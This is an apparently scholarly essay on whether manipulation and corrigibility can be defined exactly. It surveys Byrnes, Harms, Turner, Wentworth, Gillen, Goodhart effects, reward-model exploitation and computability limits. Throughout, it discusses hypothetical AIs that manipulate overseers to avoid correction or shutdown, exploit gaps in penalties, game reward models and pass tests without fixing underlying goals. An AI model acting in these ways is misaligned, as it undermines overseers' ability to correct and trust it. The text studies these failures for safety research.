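
Intent also has exact definitions. Under one of them, roughly, a system intends an action if it took the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to score higher. Checking this requires knowing the system's world model and utility function. A language model has neither as a separate part that someone could inspect.

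Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their scheme, someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. A buyer who resents the smell of cookies fits neither description well. Requiring all four properties would exclude that buyer, and also the donor form if the form does no harm. The survey concludes that without an agreed definition and reliable measurements, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people.

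### Manipulation and deception

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, has argued that manipulation may still be easier to define than deception, because manipulating people means steering them towards outcomes one prefers. Designers can therefore rule out some kinds of manipulation by specifying that an AI must not optimise for a particular outcome, such as whether its operators correct it, without having to describe the operators.

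Deception concerns whether the listener's beliefs become more or less accurate, and nobody can measure that without a model of the listener. A lie can also make beliefs more accurate, because someone with limited time and attention may misunderstand a complicated truth but get closer to the facts from a simple falsehood. Armstrong considered judging honesty by behaviour instead. For example, one AI could describe something to a human, and a second AI could try to reconstruct it from what the human passes on. The two AIs would then gain by turning the human into a reliable relay, whatever the human believed, or by replacing the human altogether.

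Carroll and colleagues find broad agreement that deceiving someone means intentionally making them believe something the deceiver thinks is false, but no such agreement about how to define manipulation. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, since true statements can manipulate too. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell the friend about real crashes. Armstrong's argument does not contradict this, because he claims only that designers can remove one motive for manipulation. An AI without that motive could still manipulate people for another reason.

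### Comparison with what the person would otherwise have wanted

Max Harms, another alignment researcher, has tried to measure the result of an influence by comparing the person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. His measure is

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\; P(V \mid \pi_0)\big).$$

Here $V$ is the person's values, $\pi$ is the AI's policy and $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing. The two distributions give the probability of each set of values under each policy. Their similarity is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they do not overlap, so a low number means the AI has changed the person's values a lot. Harms combined this measure with a formula for the person's power, but that formula turned out to have a serious flaw of its own.

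The measure correctly penalizes brainwashing, but it also penalizes a conversation about the history of philosophy that leads someone to reconsider what they care about, which Harms himself says is a bad result. A further problem is that it penalizes an AI for protecting people. If a propagandist is about to brainwash the user, the user would end up with the propagandist's values if the AI did nothing, so an AI that prevents the brainwashing lowers its own score. In the extreme case, the AI itself would have to instill the propagandist's values in the user.

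Harms accepts this objection too, and suggests comparing the person's values with what they would be if the AI had frozen for just the last minute. An AI could then build its user a refuge from the propagandist without penalty. But slow influence becomes hard to detect, because an AI that shifts someone's values slightly every minute looks nearly harmless in each comparison, even if the shifts add up to a large change.

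"Doing nothing" needs a definition as well. For a recommender system, it could mean showing random posts, showing posts in chronological order, leaving users to a competitor, or keeping them off such platforms. Each choice gives a different baseline, and people might become more extreme on their own under any of them.

### Comparison with ideal reflection

Another baseline is what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection. An AI gives counsel if it moves the person towards those conclusions, and manipulates if it moves them away. This definition classifies the conversation about philosophy correctly if the person would eventually have reached the same views. It also lets the AI oppose the propagandist.

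In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes calls the idea worth considering but doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result. A person with infinite time might go mad, and many people might never converge on true beliefs. An AI that followed these imagined conclusions might also refuse correction from the actual person. Another weakness is that the definition depends only on the direction of the influence, so hypnotising a man into a conclusion he would have reached in ten years counts as counsel rather than manipulation.

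Commenters on the essay describe two refinements. One comes from the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. According to one commenter's tentative account, the AI considers the future selves the person would become under each of its possible actions, and acts only if those selves on the whole approve. Suppose an advertisement is so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants the world full of paperclips. Most of the future selves never see it, but they can ask an honest AI what the world would look like if they had. They hate the answer, so the AI does not show the advertisement.

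The result depends on how much weight each future self gets. Suppose an experience would increase how much someone cares about cats relative to dogs by 1, and no experience would have the opposite effect. If the futures with and without the experience get equal weight, the aggregate increases by 0.5. If the experience is so complicated to create that the future containing it gets little weight, the aggregate hardly changes. The concept of manipulation does not determine these weights, so someone has to choose them.

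The other refinement replaces "manipulation" with "illegitimate change". A change of opinion is legitimate if the person, looking ahead, would trust their later opinion over their present one. Many people refuse heroin because they expect that they would enjoy it and want more, and they don't regard that later desire as an improvement. The commenter who proposes this admits that defining legitimacy is still a big question, probably as complicated as human values. Byrnes thinks "legitimate" is a better word than "not manipulative", but he does not think it is a True Name.

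### Low impact and the power to change the AI

A different strategy is to limit how much an AI changes anything. Altering a person's goals usually has large effects later on, so an AI that keeps its impact small would tend to leave those goals alone. The best-known version, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action $a$ in state $s$ by

$$\sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

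$Q_i$ measures how well the AI could achieve some auxiliary goal $i$ after the action, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. An AI that talks its owner out of shutting it down preserves its ability to achieve nearly every goal, so it receives a large penalty. But it receives the same penalty if it keeps itself running by truthfully warning the owner about a crane with a load over the street. Flattering someone into buying one brand of toothpaste instead of another incurs almost no penalty. Nayebi includes a version of this penalty in his provably corrigible agent, but only as one of five components, with separate ones for deference and truthfulness.

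Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, has also proposed a measure of how far a human can change an AI's policy:

$$\max_{p(\Pi^{H})}\; I\big(\pi^{H}_{t}\,;\,\pi^{AI}_{n} \;\big|\; s_t,\, \pi^{AI}_{t}\big).$$

$\pi^{H}_{t}$ is the human's policy now, and $\pi^{AI}_{n}$ is the AI's policy at a later time $n$. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that knowing one policy reveals about the other. The maximum runs over all probability distributions on the policies the human can think of.

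If the human can install any one of four policies in the AI, the measure is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the AI manipulates the human into installing the same policy whatever the human's own policy is, the measure drops to 0. In Turner's example, people under honest persuasion buy shoes in the color they like. If everyone buys red shoes regardless of their goals, something has manipulated them. A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposes nearly the same test, but notes that good advice also brings different people to the same answer.

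Mutual information does not depend on whether the AI does what the human asked. An AI that always installs the opposite of the requested policy still scores 2 bits, since each request leads to a different result. An AI that kills the human just before it adopts the policy the human chose also scores 2 bits. Turner points out both problems and warns that a capable AI could not safely optimise the measure.

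His measure also requires specifying in advance which policies are open to the human. In his worked example, the human is free to ignore persuasion, while manipulation has a fixed chance of working whatever the human does. Whoever builds the model decides which actions count as persuasion and which as manipulation. It is hard to say what a real person was free to ignore if an AI could predict their reactions.

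### Byrnes's argument against a True Name

Byrnes thinks this difficulty affects the whole project. His argument has four steps:

1. People distinguish counsel from manipulation by tracing an action back to someone's free will, which they imagine as having no causes of its own.
2. Nothing in the world matches this picture, because every desire has causes.
3. An AI that models people accurately will see them as systems that respond to causes, so the distinction will not constrain its plans.
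4. Nobody has found another definition that does the same job.

He concludes that manipulation probably has no True Name, or at least none that would be useful for alignment.

The claim about how people think rests on examples. Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. We say that the button press came from Bob's will and that Ahmed was his instrument. We say the same if Bob brainwashes Ahmed into wanting to press it. Byrnes adds that people call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they dislike it.

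Byrnes acknowledges that these intuitions are partly specific to Western culture. Klenk describes empirical research on the ordinary concept of manipulation as still at an early stage, and the existing studies find that people's judgements vary with context. Without mentioning free will, one commenter describes a kind of manipulation in which A tells H falsehoods or half-truths, H predictably forms false beliefs, and H then acts on them in a way that serves A. Byrnes replies that free will influences our thinking even when nobody mentions it. A more serious limitation is that the description covers only deception, so it does not apply when Bob changes what Ahmed wants without giving him any false belief.

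The second step is plausible but proves less than it may seem to, because a confused everyday idea can still have a close counterpart that is exact. Our intuitions about physics are wrong in places, but many of them still correspond roughly to rigorous concepts, as Byrnes himself says. Temperature, for example, has an exact definition and engineers depend on it, even though someone who could track every particle in a gas would not need it.

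One attempt to define agency exactly starts from the fact that an observer can predict a grandmaster's win without predicting the moves. It defines an agent as something whose results are easier to predict than its means. Byrnes finds the idea intriguing but shows that it does not help with manipulation. If an AI brainwashes him into loving paperclips and he then makes a clever plan to produce them, he is still an agent by this definition.

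The argument therefore depends mostly on its fourth step, the survey of failed definitions, and a survey cannot show that every future attempt will fail. Byrnes's point about free will makes failure less surprising, because it removes the usual reason for optimism, which is that the thing to be defined plainly exists. He contrasts manipulation with socks, which nobody has defined mathematically but which everyone is confident could be defined.

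The third step concerns what an AI would care about. Byrnes wants to build a non-manipulation motive into an AI that learns somewhat like a brain, so he needs a concept of manipulation that still makes sense to the AI as its understanding improves. He expects that the better someone can predict a person, the less sense it makes to talk about that person's free choice. This does not follow from prediction alone. If I am certain that a friend will refuse a bribe, her honesty is still the reason she refuses. Byrnes can answer that her honesty has causes too, and that a capable enough AI could change it.

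For a formal guarantee, though, people need only write a specification and prove that the system meets it, whether or not the system finds the concept useful. If an exact definition existed, the third step would not rule out a proof, but it could make one harder to obtain. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI may represent the world in terms so unlike ours that we would not recognize its plan to influence someone. Translating between its terms and ours may take too much computation, or be impossible.

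### Whether the argument would rule out human helpfulness

People share the same confused picture of free will, yet many are reliably helpful. Byrnes asks whether his argument wrongly implies that this is impossible. He considers the hopeful answer that people get by with the confused picture, and an early AI might develop it too and do much useful work before the confusion mattered.

He then compares it to the illusion that the moon follows us at night. A NASA engineer isn't harmed by this illusion because she ignores it at work and uses physics. Likewise, an AI that became skilled at predicting people would stop using the intuitive picture, which includes the idea of manipulation, when it planned.

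Human behaviour offers little reassurance. Byrnes observes that people who become good at influencing others mostly use the skill and call it inspiration or leadership. An AI that has its own goal but sincerely wants not to manipulate anyone might gradually shift people's norms towards that goal and regard this as helpful advice. Byrnes also considers making an AI socially inept, but expects a sufficiently capable system to work out how people behave anyway.

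The argument therefore doesn't rule out human helpfulness, but that helpfulness gives little support to a proof. People help without an exact definition, and they do so among others of roughly equal ability who can notice when something is wrong. Their example does show that failing to find a True Name would not by itself make safe assistance impossible. One alternative is for an AI to learn people's own judgements of which interactions are good, an approach Byrnes describes as giving up on the True Name.

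### Wentworth's argument from the parts of a mind

Wentworth expects a True Name because of how a general intelligence might work. It would split a problem into subproblems and pass each one to another copy of its problem-solving module. A module working on one subgoal could often make faster progress by overwriting another module's subgoal with its own. If modules did this all the time, the system could never carry out a complicated plan, so any powerful general intelligence must have some way to stop its modules manipulating one another. Wentworth guesses that there is one natural way to do this and that human minds may already use it.

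Byrnes replies with an example. Someone wants to look nice tonight but has only ten minutes to dry a wet sweater. The only method quick enough is a very hot dryer, which would shrink it. The person doesn't lose the goal of looking nice while working out how to dry the sweater, and Byrnes says this is because no separate part of the mind handles the drying. A person attends to one piece of the plan at a time, as one looks at one corner of a large painting, and the rest stays in the background. He concludes only that an AI should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and drop any idea that would bother the supervisor.

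Others in the discussion defend a version of the argument that does not need separate modules. Someone who wants food may set a reminder for their later self, but they do not make themselves vomit so that their later self will be hungrier and buy more. Something keeps a person's present planning in line with the rest of their goals, and explaining it might teach us about corrigibility.

The argument is a good reason to look for such a mechanism, but it might not be a definition of manipulation. One commenter suggests that a mind could plan a shopping trip in a restricted vocabulary that includes "turn left at the light" and leaves out "brainwash myself". The planner then couldn't interfere with other goals and wouldn't need a concept of manipulation. An adviser that speaks freely to people has no such restriction. Modules also receive definite subgoals from the system that created them, while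 people are often still working out what they want. Even a perfect rule for protecting fixed goals would not tell an AI how to help someone whose goals are still developing.

### The replies of Harms and Cannell

Harms answers Byrnes by separating a person's values from their plans. Telling someone that the shop is closed changes their plan to go there, but not what they value. His comparison with doing nothing applies only to values, so it permits sharing this information. It would forbid telling them intense stories about the suffering of pigs in order to change how much they care about pigs. Harms illustrates the distinction with his own drive home, when he learned that an accident had closed the road through a small town and took a detour, but wanted to get home as much as before.

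This weakens one of Byrnes's objections, that even plain facts would count as manipulation, and Byrnes amended his essay to say he may have overstated it. The distinction works well when values are easy to tell apart from plans. That is harder when someone becomes a vegetarian after learning how farms treat pigs. She may have discovered a new value, or she may have applied an old concern about suffering to facts she did not know. A specification would need a rule for deciding which. Byrnes also says he has no idea how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies, and he offers no opinion about language models.

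Jacob Cannell, who has written about AI and the brain, proposes that an AI should maximise human empowerment, roughly people's ability to influence their own future. Byrnes took him to mean that an AI would learn how to avoid being manipulated and then apply the lesson to people. Byrnes objected that an AI that wants paperclips protects that goal because losing it would mean fewer paperclips. He argued that since the AI isn't trying to discover what it wants, its experience would teach it little about people who are trying to discover what they want.

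Cannell replies that this is not quite what he meant. He agrees that an AI seeking its own empowerment could be dangerous, and that empowering people is different from not manipulating them. An AI that maximised people's long-term potential might do so best by manipulating them, as parents sometimes do with children. He regards this as a trade-off that every approach to alignment faces. He may be right, but if empowering people can involve manipulating them, empowerment cannot serve as the missing definition.

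### The precedent of cryptography

RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence in Cambridge, Massachusetts, hopes to define safety exactly, as cryptographers defined secrecy. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs; the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. They point out that people once designed ciphers by trial and error and patched them after each attack. Modern cryptography began when researchers found unexpected definitions of security, then built methods that met them under stated assumptions.

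Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in the 1980s how to define secure encryption. In a common form of the definition, an attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and guesses which one it is. The encryption is secure if every efficient attacker satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon(n),$$

where $n$ is the length of the key and $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$. Before this, "secure" had meant something like "nobody has broken it yet". The new definition covers attacks that nobody has thought of, and it requires no theory of what a spy wants or how she thinks.

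The precedent of secrecy is evidence against inferring from a history of failed definitions that no good one exists. RESI notes that definitions and methods develop together. A new method may reveal the right concept, and an impossibility result may show that the problem was badly posed. Still, success in defining secrecy does not show that manipulation can be defined in the same way, and RESI describes its own programme as a bet.

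Secrecy was also easier to define. An attacker should learn nothing useful from an encrypted message, so the definition can compare what she learns with learning nothing. The equivalent for an AI adviser is Harms's comparison with doing nothing, which fails because good advice is supposed to change people. Zero-knowledge proofs are a closer model because they permit only one effect. They convince someone that a statement is true, but don't let that person work out anything they couldn't have worked out from the truth of the statement alone. To define manipulation this way, someone would have to specify just as exactly which effects an adviser may have on a listener.

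## Why a nearly right definition can fail badly

Suppose a definition of manipulation agrees with careful human judges on 9,999 of 10,000 conversations. It would work well for auditing a system that chose its replies without regard to the definition. But if a system is rewarded for influencing people and penalised only when the definition counts the influence as manipulation, it scores best in the one conversation where the definition misses manipulation. If it can steer other conversations the same way, this undetected manipulation becomes its normal behaviour.

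This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart first proposed it in a discussion of monetary policy. *Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022) illustrates it with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the number of nails, the factory made many tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, it made nails that were more like lumps of steel. For AI, a similar proxy is whether people approve of what they see. Things that look good usually are good, but a system that optimises hard for looking good may produce things that only look good.

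### Patching a definition

According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, when programmers respond to each failure by adding a rule that penalises the system's best plan, its new best plan is often the most similar one that escapes the penalty.

In the main example, an AI has the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that. The sequence continues:

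1. The AI turns to cocaine, and the programmers penalise every prohibited drug.
2. It plans research into a drug that is on no list, and they penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people.
3. It plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, and then to pay humans to do it. They penalise both.
4. It plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily, and they penalise persuading people to use drugs.

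The AI goes back to the rubbish, and all seems well. Later it becomes capable enough to resist further edits, and it notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

Persuasion became this AI's best plan because the programmers had blocked the more direct ones, even though nobody had asked it to manipulate anyone. Williams and colleagues saw a small version of this when they filtered out false claims about bookings and their model learned to talk users out of booking. Proving that a system obeys every rule does not solve the problem, because the system can still search for the best plan that the rules allow.

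Arbital lists three conditions under which to expect this pattern. First, the system is searching for any way to achieve some result, so a blocked plan has substitutes. Second, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the substitutes. Third, the system has no complete description of what people value in that domain. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because someone who bans the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose, whereas nobody can check every possible conversation this way.

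A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* cites a real case, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which generated strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, after a rule change blocked one of its strategies, Eurisko found a similar one. The post itself asks whether an AI could learn the missing rules from enough examples without simply learning to manipulate the human.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, largely agreed with Arbital's analysis but doubted that reasonable people would build a system to maximise one thing minus a list of penalties. He thought that anyone who wants something they cannot define explicitly has to build a system that does not maximise an explicit definition. That may be good engineering advice, but a formal guarantee against manipulation still needs an explicit definition of manipulation. Arbital suggests listing the strategies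 the system may use instead of those it may not. An adviser limited to approved kinds of reply would be easier to verify but less useful.

### Wentworth's case for True Names

The patching can stop if someone finds a definition with no gaps to exploit. In Wentworth's example, engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio. They might require zero correlation between the radio signal and the internal one. Suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device broadcasts its square. The correlation is zero, yet a broadcast of 0 reveals that the internal signal is 0, and a broadcast of 1 rules that out.

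Suppose the engineers instead require zero mutual information between the broadcast and the internal signal. Then an adversary can learn nothing about the internal signal from the broadcast, however clever the analysis. Both requirements are mathematically exact, but only the second is a True Name. Wentworth's test for a True Name is to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

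He concedes that people sometimes succeed without one. Markets and reputation produced good nails before anyone had a robust mathematical theory of markets, and one-time pads, a simple kind of cipher, seemed secure long before anyone could prove it. But people also repeatedly got markets and encryption wrong, sometimes disastrously. He worries that with powerful AI, the failure would look fine until it was too late to correct.

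Commenters on *Why Agent Foundations?* raise two problems with the radio example. One says that no physical device has exactly zero mutual information, and that no finite set of measurements could confirm that one did. Another points out that engineers may not know about every output. If they forget that the device vibrates, a perfect requirement on the radio signal will not protect them. Even if manipulation has a True Name, which is disputed, the second problem would remain, because a proof covers only the kinds of influence its model includes.

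### Harms's formula for human power

An exact definition can also have a serious flaw that isn't obvious. In 2024 Max Harms proposed that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal, and offered a formula for how much power a person has. In 2025 he showed that an AI maximising the formula would ruin the world.

The idea behind the formula is that a person has power if outcomes follow their choices. Acting on certain values should then produce a better result, by those values, than acting on others would. To simplify, suppose that an action fully reveals the values behind it and that the AI can bring about any outcome. The AI chooses a rule $f$, whose first argument is the person's real values and whose second is the values their action reveals. It picks the $f$ that maximises

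$$\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[\,v(f(v',v)) - v(f(v',v'))\,\big],$$

where $v$ and $v'$ are independent draws from a fixed distribution of values that people might have. The first term measures, by the standard $v$, what happens when the person acts on $v$. The second measures, by the same standard, what happens when the person acts on their real values $v'$. Harms subtracted the second term to set a baseline. If the AI ignores what the person does, the two terms are equal and the person's power is zero, as it should be.

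Suppose two value systems, A and B, are equally likely. Each scores its own favoured outcome 1, the other's 0, and ruin −100. An obedient AI always produces the outcome that the action specifies. A ruinous AI does the same when the two arguments differ, but causes ruin when they match.

| Real values $v'$ | Revealed values $v$ | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 − 1 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
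| A | B | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−100) = 101 |
| B | A | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−100) = 101 |
| B | B | 1 − 1 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 50.5 |

The ruinous AI scores about a hundred times as high. When the arguments match, the two terms cancel, so ruin doesn't lower the AI's score. When the arguments differ, the AI obeys, and it also gains from the subtracted term, which measures what would have happened if they had matched. If ruin were worth −1,000 under both value systems instead, the AI's score would rise to 500.5.

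In real life the arguments match, because people usually act on the values they have. The AI would therefore obey only in the hypothetical cases and cause ruin in the actual one. Harms adds that the AI could easily cause ruin by first making itself incorrigible, so a formula meant to capture corrigibility rewards incorrigibility.

Harms had considered whether the AI could exploit the subtracted term. He reasoned that the AI sees only $v'$ in this term, so it could not work against $v$ in particular, and that disobeying would lower the first term. But the AI doesn't need to know $v$ to bring about an outcome that nearly everyone would hate, and it can avoid most of the reduction in the first term by disobeying only when the arguments match.

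One patch is to drop the subtracted term. In the example, the obedient AI then scores 1 and the ruinous one −49.5. But when a person's instructions are unclear, the AI would gain by serving whatever values are most common. If gathering power would help it serve most values, the AI might do so until the person makes their wishes clear.

Another patch keeps the subtraction but draws the real values in that term independently of the action. With the same three outcomes, the obedient AI scores 0.5 and the ruinous one 0.25, but the patch fails if we add a fourth outcome that A rates at 0.9 and B at −100. When a person's action reveals A, the patched formula scores an outcome by A's rating minus the average of both ratings. A's favourite outcome scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the new one scores 0.9 − (−49.55) = 50.45. The AI would therefore give that person the new outcome, which is slightly worse than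 what they asked for, because B rates it so low.

Harms did not use this example, but he disliked the second patch because it kept the minus sign, made the formula more complicated and still didn't seem to capture power. He withdrew the formula, keeping it only as a cautionary tale. He said the main lesson was not to trust his mathematics.

### When a proxy survives optimisation

Harms's formula was wrong about the cases that mattered most, but some imperfect proxies are safe to maximise. In reply to the commenter who objected that zero mutual information is unattainable, Wentworth argues that approximation alone does not cause Goodhart problems. Let $V$ be the true value of an option and $U$ the proxy, and suppose they never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\hat{x}$ is the best option by the proxy and $x^*$ is the best in truth, then

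$$V(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; U(\hat{x}) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; U(x^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; V(x^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$, however powerful the search. The error must be small for every option the system can reach, not just on average. Nayebi's theorem about provably corrigible agents relies on a similar assumption. A definition of manipulation would have to be nearly right even about kinds of influence that nobody has tried.

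A proxy with some large errors may still be safe if those errors are rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied this for language models trained on human feedback. Developers train the language model to score well on a reward model while penalising departures from the original model. The training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

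Here $\pi$ is the new model, $\pi_0$ is the original, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities differ from the original's, and is zero if they are identical. The reward $U$ is the true quality $V$ plus an error $X$.

The result depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0,$$

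which means that the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some other model has an average reward as high as anyone likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as anyone likes. If the true quality is light-tailed, such a model is on average hardly better than the original. The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text.

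Such a model can be built by making extremely high rewards slightly more common. Each change in the table below raises the average reward by at least 10. The original chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
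| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, a model can achieve the same gain through rarer and more extreme outputs while barely departing from the original. It could therefore score very well by almost always behaving like the original and very occasionally producing text with an enormous and mistaken reward. With a light tail, making the outputs rarer and more extreme leaves the departure needed for that gain about the same.

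A second theorem gives conditions under which optimisation works. Suppose the error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, the true quality has no upper limit, and the reward varies continuously. Then the average true quality of the optimal model grows without limit as developers reduce the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and searched for texts with unusually high rewards. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. Using the best text from the search 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 but raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They could not search every possible text, so a heavier tail may exist.

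Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Earlier work by Gao and colleagues found that optimising small reward models eventually lowers true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that large errors go together with poor quality. This is plausible for manipulation, since a flattering answer may earn too high a reward because it misleads the reader. Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true quality. In this example, errors occur only when true quality is between −1 and 1, so selecting for extremely high reward selects mostly for error, and true quality averages no more than about 1.

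### The argument for a limit on optimisation

If nobody can tell whether a proxy will stay accurate under optimisation, one response is to optimise it less. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Its starting premises are that developers cannot state everything they want as a mathematical objective, and that training never produces a model that fully satisfies the objective they do state, because data, computation and model size are all finite.

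Maier and colleagues then draw on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about the difference between a proxy and the true goal. If the goal has a heavier tail than this difference, selecting for a high proxy score remains useful. As the difference becomes heavier-tailed, selection stops helping and can become harmful. In the worst case, the expected value of the true goal falls without limit. Because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can measure these tails or tell when optimisation turns harmful. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity.

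The theorems cover particular families of distributions and treat optimisation as selecting models that score near the top of the proxy's range. To apply them, Maier and colleagues also assume that a true goal exists as a function that scores models, although they say that even a single person rarely has such consistent preferences. Their claim that the harmful case is a plausible default for powerful AI is a judgement, because either case is possible when the tails are unknown. The argument that a bad proxy leads to loss of control also assumes that capable agents tend to preserve themselves and resist correction.

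The argument is still a good reason for caution, but developers can't use it to decide where to put the limit. It also leaves out the feedback that makes manipulation a difficult problem. Maier and colleagues note that a recommender can change its users' behaviour, and so its own training objective, but they set this aside for simplicity.

### Whether near misses correct themselves

Christiano has argued that corrigibility is an exception to this. An AI might learn its overseer's preferences only approximately but want to act as the overseer would prefer. It could still predict that the overseer wants it to shut down on request, dislikes being misled and would like its approximation to improve. It would therefore help the overseer correct it, and would build successors that are more corrigible. Christiano describes a broad basin of attraction, in which many imperfect starting points lead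 towards the same good result. On this view, a formalisation of corrigibility can be imperfect as long as it is good enough.

He contrasts this with an AI that accepts correction only because this serves its own long-term goals. If those goals differ even slightly from the overseer's, the two may become adversaries. He also grants that some small changes to a mind could take it out of the basin, and that learned corrigibility can fail in unfamiliar situations.

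Gillen objects in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that the correction process will stop too soon. He compares it to building a cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. They will quickly fix leaks and poor handling, but most of the remaining work is predicting what salt, rust and large waves will do, which requires a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

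An AI reaches the ocean once it has helped with many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives. Gillen expects this to reveal goals that ordinary tests could not detect. For example, an AI might behave well by consulting an imagined overseer, but only while it believes that the overseer knows more than it does. Training against visible failures may only teach the AI to pass the tests, leaving engineers without evidence that something is wrong. Better monitoring would help a little, he says, but he considers this route to powerful AI almost certain to fail.

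One commenter asks why an AI could not notice such a change as it happened and warn its developers. Gillen accepts that this is possible when the change is gradual, but he expects many changes to be too quick or too messy. Another commenter points out that people often lose their religious faith in stages, and Gillen agrees the comparison is fair. His estimate depends on imagining how a future AI might work inside, and he acknowledges that this could make him too pessimistic or not pessimistic enough.

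Harms had relied on the basin in his own proposal, but Gillen persuaded him to change his mind. Harms now says that the picture confuses closeness in behaviour with closeness in design. An AI may behave almost as a perfectly corrigible one would, yet need a completely different design to become perfectly corrigible. A small change to its program could also make it much less corrigible. He also expects the warning signs to disappear before the underlying problems do, as when a mechanic stops an engine's rattle without finding the cause.

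Gillen and Harms still agree on a good deal. In a debate moderated by Liron Shapira, Gillen called corrigibility a very good target but said he objected to reaching it by finding and patching failures. Harms thinks nobody should build superintelligence now, but that a company determined to try would do less badly if it aimed for corrigibility. There is little evidence to settle their disagreement. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harms, essentially nobody has followed up the proposal with benchmarks, training runs or experimental papers.

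Christiano is right that a near miss is less dangerous if the system wants people to find the error, but those people must also remain able to judge what needs correcting. Gillen notes that an AI working with a human on its own next version has a strong incentive to let the human make certain mistakes, or even encourage them. Harms's proposal relies on a strict preference against manipulation to prevent this. If the AI's notion of manipulation is slightly wrong, it may influence the person who is supposed to notice the error, so this part of the definition has less room for error than the rest.

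### Whether the failed formula counts against formal work

Harms's formula is a warning to anyone who hopes to prove an AI safe. The formula was exact and Harms understood the subject, but no researcher who read it seems to have noticed the flaw for about a year. Someone could have given a valid proof that a system maximised the formula, and that system would have been ready to ruin the world.

The failure also shows that writing an idea as a formula makes it easier to test. An instruction to empower people without manipulating them is too vague for anyone to calculate what an optimising system would do with it. Once Harms had written the idea as a formula, a few lines of algebra that anyone can check were enough to refute it. A computer could also have found the problem by scoring every possible rule $f$, because two value systems and three outcomes allow only 81 of them, and the ruinous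 one scores highest.

On balance, the episode supports writing definitions formally but counts against trusting them because they are formal. Few people had checked Harms's mathematics, and he says none of his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had examined the formula thoroughly. More checking would have helped, but small examples can mislead. The second patch would pass the same exhaustive test with three outcomes, and its flaw appears only when someone thinks to add the fourth.

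## What the theory of computation rules out

Even if someone found an exact definition of manipulation that left no gaps to exploit, developers would still have to check that a given AI system meets it. Since the 1930s, computer scientists have known that no procedure can answer certain questions about programs correctly in every case. Several recent papers conclude from this that nobody can verify the safety of an advanced AI.

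### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it.

His proof assumes that a solver exists and derives a contradiction. Let $D(p, x)$ be a program that always finishes and correctly returns "halts" or "runs forever" for program $p$ on input $x$. The text of a program is data, so a program can take its own text as input. We can then use $D$ to write a program $G$ that takes any program $p$ and computes $D(p, p)$. If the result is "halts", $G$ enters an endless loop. If the result is "runs forever", $G$ stops.

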